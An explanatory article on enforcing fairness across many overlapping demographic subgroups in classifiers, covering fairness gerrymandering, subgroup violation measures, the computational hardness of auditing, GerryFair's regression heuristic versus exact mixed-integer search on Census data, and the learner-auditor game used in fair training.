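# Algorithms that enforce fairness across many overlapping groups, and what they cost in accuracy

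## What it means to be fair to many overlapping groups

A binary classifier is a rule that gives each case one of two labels, positive (1) or negative (0). Lenders use such rules to approve loans, employers to sort applicants, and courts to flag defendants who seem likely to reoffend. A learning algorithm builds the rule from past cases with recorded outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid. The classifier's error is the share of cases in which its label differs from the recorded outcome.

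Research on algorithmic fairness compares rates between groups defined by protected attributes, which are recorded traits such as race, sex or age on which unequal treatment is a concern. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the classifier labels positive, and statistical parity requires every group to have the same selection rate. A group's false positive rate is the share labelled positive among only those members whose true outcome is negative. Which rate matters depends on what the label leads to. If a positive label means a job offer, people will mostly care about selection rates. If it means "likely to commit a violent crime", a false positive is a harmless person treated as dangerous, so it is more natural to equalise false positive rates.

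Most fairness measures consider one attribute at a time, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026). *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) defines this approach, called marginal fairness, as requiring that for every value of every protected attribute, the group of people with that value has a rate close to the overall rate. With two sexes and two races, there are four groups: men, women, black people and white people. The check is easy to run because the groups are few and usually large.

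### A classifier that passes every single-attribute check

A classifier can also easily pass while treating some people very badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Race (black or white) and sex (male or female) are independent and evenly split, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population. The classifier accepts only black men and white women.

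| Group | Share of population | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 50% |
| Women | 50% | 50% |
| Black people | 50% | 50% |
| White people | 50% | 50% |
| Black men | 25% | 100% |
| White women | 25% | 100% |
| Black women | 25% | 0% |
| White men | 25% | 0% |

Every single-attribute rate is 50%, because each one averages a combination that always gets in with a combination that never does. If half the people in each combination are truly positive, false positive rates follow the same pattern, at 50% for each of the four large groups and either 0% or 100% for each combination. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side, though they stress that it can happen without anyone intending it.

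A court in the 1970s heard a real case with much the same structure as this artificial example. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, describes *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five black women sued the company over its seniority system. General Motors had hired no black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The district court would consider a claim of race discrimination or one of sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". Because the company had hired white women before 1964, the court found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. It also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another suit against General Motors. Crenshaw concluded that this reasoning protects black women only as far as their experience coincides with that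 of white women or of black men. Other courts disagreed, and one held in 1980 that federal employment law does protect black women as such. The parallel with the example is loose in one respect, since nobody showed that General Motors hired men and women at equal rates, but in both cases checking each attribute separately could not reveal what happened to people at the intersection.

### Subgroup fairness and the violation γ

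The remedy that Kearns and colleagues proposed is to demand approximately equal rates across a much larger collection of groups, the group family, written G. A subgroup is any set of people picked out by a rule over protected attributes, such as "black and female", and subgroups may overlap. For selection rates, a classifier satisfies subgroup fairness at level γ (gamma) if every group in the family meets this condition:

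(share of the data in the group) × |selection rate in the group − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

The left-hand side is the group's violation. In the example, Black women are 0.25 of the population and their selection rate is 0, which is 0.5 below the overall rate, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other three intersections have the same violation, and the four single-attribute groups have a violation of zero.

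For false positive rates, the formula has the same form, except that the share counts only the group's truly negative cases, still as a fraction of all the data. If half of the black women are truly negative, their share is 0.125. The gap between their false positive rate and the overall one is again 0.5, so the violation is 0.0625. Because the same unequal treatment produces a smaller number here, values of γ for the two kinds of rate are not directly comparable.

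Němeček and colleagues point out that, once multiplied out, the violation for selection rates is the difference between the share of the population that is both in the group and selected and what that share would be if selection had nothing to do with membership. For example, if half of everyone is selected and black women are a quarter of the population, selected black women should make up 12.5% of the population. If there are none, the violation is 0.125. It follows that the violation for selection rates can never exceed 0.25, so a γ of 0.01 is less strict than it would be on a scale running to 1. It allows a gap of four percentage points in a group that makes up a quarter of the data, and ten points in a group that makes up a tenth. The allowed gap keeps growing as groups shrink, and Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*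 that a group whose share is below γ has essentially no protection.

When groups have no members in common, their shortfalls and excesses add up. Black women have a shortfall of 0.125 and white women an excess of 0.125, so the total for women is zero. Violations small enough to pass separately can also add up to one that fails. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with forty people, ten in each combination of two attributes. The classifier selects nine out of ten in both combinations where the first attribute is 0, and one out of ten in both combinations where it is 1. Overall it selects half. Each combination has a violation of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, so all four pass at γ = 0.1. But the twenty people whose first attribute is 0 are half the data and also have a selection rate of 90%, so their violation as a group is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

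A family of groups that contains only the finest intersections can therefore miss unfairness to a whole sex or race. Kim and colleagues add that a classifier that is fair to most intersections but unfair to "all women" would be hard to defend in public. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) also want the family to include both the broad groups and the intersections.

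### How quickly the groups multiply

The simplest families of groups are defined by conjunctions, which are rules that require several attribute values at once. If a rule must fix all of d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d possible combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024. If a rule can also leave attributes open, so that "women" and "black women" both count as groups, each attribute has three settings (yes, no or either), and ten attributes give 59,049 rules, including one that covers everybody.

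Real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 combinations that a fairness audit in Europe might face, based on three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. That count leaves out age. Němeček and colleagues counted the groups that can be defined by combining attribute values in US Census data from California. A data set with four protected attributes had 1,229 groups. Another, with twelve, had 56,008,799, or about 400 for every person in it.

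Linear threshold rules define a richer family of groups. Each rule gives every protected attribute a weight, adds up the weighted values for a person, and puts the person in the group if the total reaches a threshold. If "black" and "female" each have a weight of 1, a threshold of 2 picks out black women, and a threshold of 1 picks out everyone who is black, female, or both. Threshold rules can express every conjunction. They can also use numerical attributes, such as age, and the family is then infinite because the weights can vary continuously. Kearns and colleagues used this family with 18 protected attributes in their first experiment.

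Threshold rules are a richer family than conjunctions, but they are harder to interpret. In one of the Census data sets, the conjunction with the largest disparity that Němeček and colleagues found was "female and white". The corresponding threshold rule was an inequality with 18 weights, and it is hard to tell from it who belongs to the group. A threshold rule can also join parts of several disadvantaged groups into one, so requiring fairness over all threshold rules constrains the classifier more than requiring it over conjunctions, and will probably reduce its accuracy more.

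### Why the family cannot include every group

Even threshold rules leave some groups out. Two yes-or-no attributes divide people into four combinations, which can be combined into sixteen sets, including the empty set. Threshold rules can pick out fourteen of them. The two they miss are "black men and white women", whom the classifier in the example accepts, and "black women and white men", whom it rejects. Each of these two sets contains half the population and has a gap of 0.5, so its violation is 0.25, twice that of any single intersection.

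If equal selection rates were required for every possible set of people, only a classifier that accepts everyone or no one would meet the requirement. Under any other classifier, the group of people it accepts has a selection rate of 100%, which is higher than the overall rate.

For error rates, Kearns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group made up of the people the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that 500 people out of 1,000 are truly negative and that the classifier labels 50 of them positive. The overall false positive rate is 10%, but the rate in a group made up of those 50 people is 100%. The violation is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is the group's share of the 1,000 people times the gap between the two rates. The 50 people need have nothing in common except the mistake. Retraining might correct their labels, but if the new classifier labels some negative people positive and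 others correctly, someone can define a new group made up of the people it mislabels. Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in the data.

Kearns and colleagues fix the family of groups before looking at the classifier's mistakes, and admit only groups that a fairly simple rule over protected attributes can describe. "Simple" here means that the family of rules has a bounded VC dimension, which measures how many different ways the rules can divide up a set of points. With a large enough sample, the violations measured in the sample are then close to those in the population for all the groups at once. They present the result as a middle way between fairness for a handful of broad groups, which guarantees an individual very little, and individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment and seems to need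 much stronger assumptions about the data. Multicalibration, a proposal from the same period, keeps the large family of groups but requires accurate predicted probabilities within each group instead of equal rates.

None of this settles which attributes belong on the list. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that a survey with six religions, seven races, twenty countries of origin and three sexual orientations already yields more than a thousand groups, and that it is unclear where to stop splitting. The judge in *DeGraffenreid* had a similar worry about protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The objection has some merit, because a designer can use a bound on the VC dimension to judge how rich a family of groups the data can support, but not to decide who deserves protection. In practice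 someone has to draw up a list. Facebook's hate speech policy, which Kearns and colleagues cite from a 2017 ProPublica investigation, listed attributes including race, sex, religious affiliation, national origin and serious disability or disease, and protected any group definable by a combination of them.

### The trade-off curve and the cost in accuracy

A classifier that labels everyone positive, or everyone negative, satisfies subgroup fairness for any family of groups because its rates are identical in every group. Such a classifier is useless, so the practical question is how much error a less trivial one adds.

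Each trained model can be plotted as a point by its error and its largest violation. Suppose that one model has 12% error and a violation of 0.03, a second has 14% and 0.01, and a third has 15% and 0.02. The second is better than the third on both measures, so there is no reason to choose the third. The first and second are both on the trade-off curve, which consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. Kearns and colleagues compute this curve from all the models that arise during training, over many settings of γ. They regard the choice of a point on it as a policy decision that would differ between online advertising and criminal sentencing.

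The loss in accuracy is the error that the fairness constraint adds, compared with the same class of model trained on the same data without it. If the 12% model is the unconstrained one, moving to the second model adds two percentage points of error. The model class must be the same because comparing a fair linear rule with an unconstrained neural network would mix the effect of the constraint with the effect of using a simpler model. The measure also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. Foulds and colleagues object that these outcomes are often products of unfair conditions, as when poverty and discrimination lower a student's grades, so some of the measured loss may not make decisions worse.

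The loss of accuracy depends on how the true outcomes relate to the groups, and the race-and-sex example shows both extremes. Take a classifier that sees only race and sex. If the outcomes are unrelated to either, its error is 50% whatever it predicts, so equalising the rates loses no accuracy. Now suppose the truly positive people are exactly the black men and the white women. The unconstrained classifier makes no errors, but it has a violation of 0.125 for selection rates. Exact statistical parity would force it to accept all four combinations at the same rate, which means 50% error, and allowing a violation of γ = 0.01 would lower that only to 46%. A constraint on false positive rates would not reduce accuracy in this second case, because a classifier without errors has no false positives in any group.

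## Finding the worst-treated group

Checking a classifier for subgroup fairness means finding the group with the largest violation, or showing that no group in the family has a violation above γ. Kearns and colleagues call this auditing, and the search procedure is the auditor. It needs each person's protected attributes, true outcome and decision, but none of the classifier's other inputs, so an outside body could audit a credit score without seeing the lender's proprietary data.

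Measuring the fairness violation for one group takes a single pass through the data. An auditor can measure every group if there are a thousand or so, but this becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. If linear threshold rules define the groups, the number of different groups in a fixed data set is finite, but it can grow as a power of the number of people, with an exponent that rises with the number of attributes. The auditor then needs a way to find the worst-treated group without measuring every one.

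### Auditing as prediction

Kearns and colleagues showed that this search is equivalent to a familiar learning problem, in which the goal is to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. If no rule in the family can do this better than chance, every group is getting about the same rate. Any rule that does beat chance leads to a group with a violation. The equivalence is simplest when the classifier selects exactly half of all people, so that chance means 50% accuracy.

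Start with an unfairly treated group. Suppose its share of the population is α and its selection rate is 1/2 − β, so its violation is γ = αβ. Predict "rejected" for everyone in the group and "selected" for everyone else. Inside the group, the prediction is right for a share 1/2 + β of the members. Outside it, the selection rate must be above one half, because the two parts average to one half, so the prediction is right more than half the time there too. Overall:

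accuracy ≥ α(1/2 + β) + (1 − α)(1/2) = 1/2 + γ

If the classifier favours the group instead, the opposite prediction works in the same way.

Now start with a rule that predicts the decisions with accuracy 1/2 + e, where e is its edge over chance. The rule splits people into those it marks "selected" and those it marks "rejected". Subtracting one half from its accuracy leaves two terms:

e = (share marked "selected") × (their selection rate − 1/2) + (share marked "rejected") × (1/2 − their selection rate)

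Since the terms add up to e, at least one of them is e/2 or more. Apart from its sign, each term is the violation of either the group the rule marks "selected" or the group its negation picks out. One of these groups therefore has a violation of at least e/2.

These bounds are a little loose. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, derived an exact identity: when the selection rate is one half, the violation equals half the edge. The two terms above are always equal, because any surplus of selected people on one side of the split is matched by an equal shortfall on the other. In the race-and-sex example, the classifier selects only black men and white women. The rule "black women are rejected and everyone else is selected" is wrong only about white men, so it is 75% accurate. Its edge is therefore 0.25, and the violation for black women is 0.125.

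Agnostic learning is the task of finding the most accurate rule in a family when there may be no rule that fits perfectly. Weak agnostic learning only requires finding a rule that beats chance by some margin, if one exists. Kearns and colleagues proved that a method for weak agnostic learning of a family of rules can be turned into a method for auditing the same family, and vice versa, with some loss of precision. If the largest violation is 0.02, their bounds guarantee that a perfect learner will find a group with a violation of at least 0.01. The exact identity implies that it will find a group with the full 0.02.

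The theorem assumes that the negation of every rule in the family also belongs to the family. Families of conjunctions don't meet this condition. For example, the negation of "black women" is "everyone except black women", which is not a conjunction. An auditor can avoid this problem by searching twice, once for a rule that predicts selection and once for a rule that predicts rejection.

### Other selection rates, and false positives

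When the selection rate is far from one half, plain accuracy is a poor guide to which groups are treated differently. Suppose a classifier selects 10% of people, and half of those it selects come from a group that makes up 20% of the population. The group's violation is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. The rule "members are selected, others are not" predicts the decisions with 80% accuracy, while the rule "nobody is selected" is 90% accurate but doesn't identify any group.

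Hsu and colleagues deal with this by using an identity that changes the benchmark. The rule about the group would be right 74% of the time if selection had nothing to do with membership. It is actually right 80% of the time, and the violation is half of the difference, or 0.03. To use an ordinary learner, they search one group size at a time, in small steps, because the benchmark is the same for all groups of a given size. Other auditors change the weights of the examples.

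An auditor can check false positives with the same method used for selection rates. The auditor removes everyone whose true outcome is positive, then predicts which of the remaining people were labelled positive. Němeček and colleagues state that the false positive violation equals the selection-rate violation among the truly negative cases, multiplied by the share of cases that are truly negative. This is why black women's violation in the race-and-sex example is half as large for false positives as for selection rates.

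### Why no fast method always works

Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, it is also intractable in the worst case, even for very simple rules. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the auditing problem for conjunctions, linear thresholds or polynomial thresholds of bounded degree. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The obstacle is computation rather than data, since the sample needed to estimate the rates of all 2^d combinations of d attributes grows only in proportion to d.

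Auditing seems to be hard even on well-behaved data, not only in worst cases that may be contrived. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow independent normal distributions and found that auditing over linear threshold groups remains hard, assuming the hardness of Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography. The task in that problem is to tell whether many noisy equations share a hidden vector.

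The proof turns such equations into a classifier. If there is a hidden vector, the classifier's decisions alternate between accept and reject in narrow stripes along the vector's direction, so a threshold rule that cuts between the right stripes defines a group with a fairness violation. Without a hidden vector, the decisions are coin flips and every group's violation is exactly zero. Any fast auditor that distinguishes these cases would solve the cryptographic problem, even if it reported only that an unfairly treated group existed and not which one.

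Hsu and colleagues also had a positive result for threshold rules that pass through the origin, so that every group contains half the population. For any fixed margin of error, they gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a group within that margin of the worst one. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, have since shown that there is little room for improvement. Under the same cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a margin of 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c), where d is the number of attributes and c is any constant above zero. That margin shrinks extremely slowly as attributes are added, so even modestly greater precision on larger problems can be out of reach for polynomial-time algorithms.

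These theorems rule out any auditing method that is both fast and guaranteed to work on every data set, but they don't make it impossible to audit a real classifier. They describe how running time grows with the number of attributes, and real audits usually involve perhaps four to twenty, most of them categories rather than normally distributed numbers.

### The regression shortcut in GerryFair

The equivalence holds separately for each data distribution, so any learning method that does well on a particular data set can also audit that data set. Practitioners routinely use logistic regression, boosting and neural networks on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues took the same approach in their software, GerryFair, which uses linear regression.

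GerryFair treats the search as cost-sensitive classification, in which each person has a price for being labelled 1 (in the group) or 0 (outside it). Consider again a classifier that wrongly labels 50 of 500 truly negative people positive, in a data set of 1,000. To look for a group with too many false positives, the auditor sets these prices:

| Person | Price of including them | Price of leaving them out |
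|---|---|---|
| Truly negative, labelled positive | −0.0009 | 0 |
| Truly negative, labelled negative | +0.0001 | 0 |
| Truly positive | 0 | 0 |

The 0.0009 is the gap between 1 and the overall false positive rate of 0.1, divided by 1,000, and the 0.0001 is that rate divided by 1,000. If a group's false positive rate is above average, its members' weights add up to minus its violation. The group with the lowest total is therefore the one with the largest excess of false positives. A second search with the signs reversed looks for groups with too few.

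Finding the threshold rule with the lowest loss exactly is intractable. According to the documentation of AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that includes GerryFair, the software uses two regressions instead. One predicts the loss from labelling a person 0, which leaves them out of the group, and the other predicts the loss from labelling them 1, which includes them. Each person gets the label with the lower predicted loss. Leaving someone out always has zero loss, so the group consists of everyone whose predicted loss from inclusion is below zero. Because the prediction is a weighted sum of protected attributes, this is a linear threshold group, the only type that the original code from algowatchPenn supports.

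This shortcut is very fast and often works. Suppose race and sex are again independent and evenly split, and an employer accepts everyone except black women. The overall selection rate is 75%. A linear regression of the decisions on race and sex predicts 25% for black women, 75% for black men and white women, and 125% for white men. Only black women have a predicted rate below the overall rate, so the shortcut picks out exactly the right group.

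The regression shortcut can fail on the example that motivated subgroup fairness, the classifier that accepts only black men and white women. Neither race nor sex alone has any relation to the decisions, so the best-fitting regression predicts 50% for everybody. The auditor therefore finds no group, although black women have a violation of 0.125 and a threshold rule can describe them. Real data are seldom so perfectly balanced, and mistreatment at an intersection will usually leave some trace in the single attributes for the regression to pick up. But regression minimises squared prediction error, which is not the quantity the auditor needs to optimise, and the two are not guaranteed to pick out the same group. Hsu and colleagues note that, in general, these heuristics have no guarantee even in principle.

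If a heuristic audit reports a group, anyone can verify the violation by counting that group's members and decisions. If it reports nothing, either there is no such group or the search missed it. Even without statistical error, the largest violation it reports is therefore only a lower bound on the largest violation in the data.

### An exact search for conjunctions

An exact search takes longer but can establish that no worse-treated group exists. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, developed one for groups defined by conjunctions. Their measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD), is the largest difference, over all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of one population and its share of another. The populations might be a training set and a census, or the people a classifier accepts and those it rejects. In the race-and-sex example,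 black women make up none of the accepted and half of the rejected, a difference of 0.5, and no other conjunction has a larger difference.

Finding this subgroup is again a prediction problem. The auditor weights the accepted and rejected people so that each side counts equally, then looks for the conjunction that best separates them. With equal weights, predicting that "nobody is selected" no longer scores well, even when selection rates are lopsided.

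In 2026, Němeček and colleagues proved that MSD and the selection-rate violation always single out the same subgroup. The proof is short. Let s be the overall selection rate, α the group's share of the population, and r its selection rate. The group's share of the accepted people is αr/s, and its share of the rejected people is α(1 − r)/(1 − s). Subtracting gives:

αr/s − α(1 − r)/(1 − s) = α(r − s) / (s(1 − s))

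Ignoring the sign, the numerator on the right-hand side is the group's violation. The denominator depends only on the overall selection rate, so it is the same for every group and doesn't affect which group is worst treated. But it makes the MSD larger than the violation, by a factor of four at a selection rate of 50% and about eleven at 10%. An auditor who wants to test for γ = 0.01 must therefore convert that threshold to the MSD's scale.

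The method finds the worst-treated group with mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Each group is defined by a rule that requires certain attribute values. Each possible value gets a variable that is 1 if the rule requires it and 0 if it does not. Each person also gets a variable for membership, which constraints set to 1 if the person has every required value and 0 otherwise. The solver then searches for the rule that gives the largest difference in shares. It explores the possible rules as a branching tree and calculates an upper limit on the difference that any rule further along each branch could give. If that limit is below the largest difference found so far, it discards the branch. When no branches remain, the group with the largest difference found is the worst-treated group in the data.

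The membership variables for conjunctions do not have to be declared as whole numbers, because the constraints already push them to 0 or 1. The number of variables that must be declared as whole numbers therefore grows with the number of attribute values, not the number of people. Linear threshold groups, however, need one such variable for each person, or at least for each distinct combination of attributes, which makes the problem much harder.

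In the 2025 experiments, Němeček and colleagues ran the conjunction search on ten Census data sets, one of which had more than five billion subgroups. They used five sample sizes and five random seeds for each data set, for a total of 250 runs, and limited each run to ten minutes. The solver found the optimum in all but 13 runs, which were on three data sets that combined many attributes with many people. They also tried two heuristic rule learners, Ripper and BRCG, which gave different answers with different random seeds even on the full data, where the seed should make no difference. The exact search is available in *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit that outputs the most affected subgroup.

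### The 2026 comparison on Census data

Němeček and colleagues compared the exact search directly with GerryFair in 2026, on five prediction tasks built from the 2018 Census survey of California.

| Data set | Outcome | Records | Protected attributes | Conjunction subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | Earns over $50,000 | 195,665 | 4 | 1,229 |
| ACS Travel Time | Long commute | 172,508 | 6 | 47,339 |
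| ACS Mobility | Same address as a year ago | 80,329 | 11 | 11,567,699 |
| ACS Employment | Has a job | 378,817 | 11 | 18,381,599 |
| ACS Public Coverage | Has public health insurance | 138,554 | 12 | 56,008,799 |

They drew five random subsamples of each data set and used 50,000 people for the search. They used the recorded outcomes in place of a classifier's decisions, so the audit measured disparities in the data, or equivalently in a classifier that makes no errors. Each search had a time limit of 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. They searched among conjunctions and linear threshold groups, and in each case tried both the violation and the MSD as the quantity to maximise.

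For conjunctions, the solver proved its answers optimal on all five data sets, and the two measures led to the same subgroups, as the theorem requires. For linear threshold groups, which allow a like-for-like comparison with GerryFair, the solver consistently found notably larger violations than GerryFair. The results are in a bar chart without exact values, so the difference on each data set is hard to measure precisely. The solver never finished proving optimality for the linear groups, and the two measures led to different groups, so at least some of these larger violations are not the largest possible.

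The two methods are not fully independent, because the linear search started from GerryFair's own group wherever that group was numerically stable, and from a logistic regression otherwise. A search that starts from GerryFair's answer can hardly end with a worse one. This does not matter much for auditing, because the improvement still shows that GerryFair had not found the worst-treated group. Němeček and colleagues conclude that GerryFair might declare a classifier fair at some level γ when it is unfair to some group at that level.

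The search for conjunctions gave the same results in ten minutes as in the full 10,000 seconds. With five minutes, it sometimes failed to reach the optimum, though on some data sets it already beat GerryFair. On ACS Income, which has 1,229 subgroups, the conjunction search was faster than GerryFair.

### What a time limit does to the guarantee

If the solver finishes, no group in the family has a larger violation in that sample than the one it found. If time runs out first, the violation found is still real, but its size is again only a lower bound on the largest one. The guarantee then depends on the upper limit the solver has reached. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the largest violation found when the search stops is 0.006. If the solver has shown that no group can exceed 0.009, the classifier passes. If the upper limit is still 0.03, the audit is inconclusive, and reporting 0.006 as the largest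 violation would be a mistake.

An auditor who needs only a pass or fail can check whether any group reaches γ instead of searching for the worst one, which is easier. Němeček and colleagues did this when they used the search inside training, with a five-minute limit on each check. Some of the resulting rule-based classifiers exceeded the permitted violation on their own training data. The researchers say the auditor ran out of time before finding the offending group, so training continued as if there were none.

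Even a completed search is not strictly a proof. Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get some of their speed from rounding and from complicated shortcuts for discarding branches, which can make a solver wrongly report that no solution exists. For most audits, this risk is probably much smaller than the risk that a regression misses a group. A more practical limit is that a proof covers only the family of groups searched. A proof for conjunctions covers groups such as "white women aged 40 to 49", once someone has divided age into bands, but not the wider family of threshold groups, for which the solver ran for nearly three hours without producing a proof.

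## Training a classifier as a game between a learner and an auditor

Once an audit has found the worst-treated group, retraining the classifier with a penalty on that group's violation may make it treat another group badly, and a penalty for that second group can undo the first repair. Researchers have therefore made every group in the family a constraint in one optimisation problem, which is to minimise error while keeping every violation at or below γ.

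### One multiplier for each constraint

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, solved this problem for a small number of groups. They start from the fact that a selection rate is an average of decisions, so a limit on the gap between two rates is a linear inequality. Each group needs two of them:

selection rate in the group − overall selection rate ≤ ε

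overall selection rate − selection rate in the group ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap allowed, whereas γ limits the gap multiplied by the group's share of the data. False positive rates fit the same form, but calibration does not, because it concerns the people who receive a particular prediction, and changing the classifier changes who those people are.

The next step is to allow randomised classifiers. A randomised classifier assigns a probability to each classifier in a set and uses those probabilities to draw one at random for each decision. Its error and selection rates are the weighted averages of its members' error and selection rates, so the problem becomes linear in the probabilities.

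Each constraint then gets a multiplier, λ (lambda), which works as a price on breaking it. Adding these charges to the error gives a quantity known as the Lagrangian:

L = error + the sum, over all constraints, of λ × (gap − ε)

Suppose the classifier selects 60% of men and 50% of people overall, with ε = 0.02 and a multiplier of 0.5. The gap of 0.10 exceeds ε by 0.08, so the penalty is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, equivalent to four percentage points of error.

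Now imagine an opponent who sets the multipliers to make L as large as possible. If the classifier breaks a constraint, the opponent can raise that multiplier and increase L without limit. If it breaks none, the opponent can do no better than set every multiplier to zero, and L is just the error. The classifier that does best against this opponent is therefore the most accurate fair one. This is a zero-sum game, and its solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number B, then approach the equilibrium in rounds:

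1. Every constraint has a score θ, which starts at zero. Its multiplier is B × exp(θ), divided by one plus the sum of exp(θ) over all constraints.
2. The algorithm converts the multipliers into a cost for each possible label of each training example, and a cost-sensitive learner returns the classifier with the lowest total cost.
3. Each score rises or falls in proportion to gap − ε for the new classifier, so constraints that it breaks become more expensive.
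4. The algorithm averages all the classifiers so far, and all the multipliers so far. It stops when neither side could gain more than a small tolerance ν (nu) by departing from these averages.

The output is the average of the classifiers from all the rounds, meaning a randomised classifier that picks one of them at random. The method is called exponentiated gradient because it exponentiates the scores.

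As an example of the costs in the second step, suppose men and women each make up half of the data, and the multipliers on selecting men too often and on selecting women too seldom are both 0.1. Labelling a man positive then costs 0.2 more, and labelling a woman positive costs 0.2 less, on a scale where one mistake costs 1. The learner can be any program that accepts weighted examples, because each example can carry the label with the lower cost and a weight equal to the difference between its two costs. Agarwal and colleagues used ordinary logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The learner needs no information about groups, and the finished classifier doesn't need anyone's protected attributes to make a decision.

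### Why this breaks down with millions of groups

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for equal selection rates across k groups, the method needs at most 16B² ln(2k + 1)/ν² rounds. Going from 4 groups to the 56,008,799 conjunctions in the largest Census family multiplies that bound by only about eight, so the number of rounds is not the obstacle.

The problem is the amount of computation in each round. The third step requires the current gap for every group, and each group has two multipliers to store and update. With 56 million groups and 138,554 people, each round involves 112 million multipliers and, if done directly, nearly eight trillion checks of whether a person belongs to a group. For threshold rules, the number of groups can be far larger. Kearns and colleagues took much of their approach from an earlier version of this method, but departed from it because keeping a separate multiplier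 for each group is impractical when there are so many.

### Penalising only the worst-treated group

Their version also starts from a linear program. A fixed data set of n people makes it finite, even if the classifiers and groups come from infinite families, because two classifiers that label all n people identically are interchangeable, and so are two rules that pick out the same members. The program has one variable for each possible labelling, namely its probability in the randomised classifier, and two constraints for each distinct group:

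minimise the average error of the randomised classifier, subject to

α × (overall false positive rate − false positive rate in the group) ≤ γ

α × (false positive rate in the group − overall false positive rate) ≤ γ

Here α is the fraction of all the data that is both in the group and truly negative. A solution always exists, since giving everyone the same label satisfies every constraint. The program is far too large to write out, so the algorithms work on the equivalent game.

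In this game the learner chooses a classifier and the auditor chooses penalties on groups, which can total at most C. The learner tries to minimise, and the auditor to maximise, the error plus the sum over groups of each penalty times the amount by which that group's violation exceeds γ. Because this sum is linear in the penalties, the auditor can do no better than to put all of C on the group with the largest excess, or to set no penalties if no group exceeds γ. The auditor therefore only needs to find the worst-treated group, which is what an audit looks for.

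Both sides' best responses are cost-sensitive classification problems. The auditor's has the same prices as an ordinary audit, except that when the classifier is randomised, each person's decision becomes a probability. For the learner, labelling anyone 0 costs nothing, and labelling a truly positive person 1 costs −1/n, a reward for being right. For a truly negative person, the cost of the label 1 is:

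1/n + (1/n) × the sum, over penalised groups, of λ × (the group's share of negative cases − m)

where m is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 if not. The penalty λ counts as positive if the group has too few false positives and as negative if it has too many.

### One round on the race-and-sex example

In the example of the classifier that accepts only black men and white women, half the people in each combination of race and sex are truly positive. Black women make up a quarter of the negative cases, and the classifier falsely accepts none of them, compared with 50% of negative cases overall. Their violation is 0.0625, the same as for the other three combinations, so the auditor could pick any of the four. Suppose it picks black women and sets a penalty of C = 10.

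| Person | Cost of a positive label before the penalty | Cost after it |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, any group | −1/n | −1/n |
| Truly negative black woman | 1/n | (1 + 10 × (0.25 − 1))/n = −6.5/n |
| Any other truly negative person | 1/n | (1 + 10 × 0.25)/n = 3.5/n |

The learner's reward for falsely accepting a black woman is now more than six times its reward for correctly accepting someone. Rewarding false positives is morally contentious wherever a positive label harms the person who gets it. False positives among everyone else are penalized more heavily than before, because they raise the overall false positive rate and so widen the gap between it and the rate for black women. Before the penalty, the learner would accept anyone more than 50% likely to be positive. Now it accepts every black woman, and accepts other people only if they are more than 78% likely to be positive.

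If the learner sees only race and sex, everyone is 50% likely to be positive, so its best response is to accept all black women and reject everyone else. This classifier is at least as unfair as the one it replaces, but in the opposite direction. If each side responded only to the other's latest move, they could go back and forth forever.

Averaging the old and new rules reduces the swings. A randomised classifier that uses each rule half the time has a false positive rate of 50% for black men, white women and black women, and zero for white men. The overall rate is 37.5%, so white men now have the largest violation, about 0.047, and the next penalty applies to that group.

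### The guarantee, and what the cap on penalties does to it

Kearns and colleagues prove that at an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than ν by changing its strategy, the randomised classifier's error is at most 2ν above that of the best fair classifier, and no violation exceeds γ + (1 + 2ν)/C. This holds because the learner can always choose the best fair classifier, which incurs no penalties, so the learner's error and penalties together cannot be much higher than that classifier's error. Setting the tolerance to ν/2 and C proportional to 1/ν gives their main theorem, which guarantees error within ν of the best fair classifier's and violations of at most γ plus a constant times ν.

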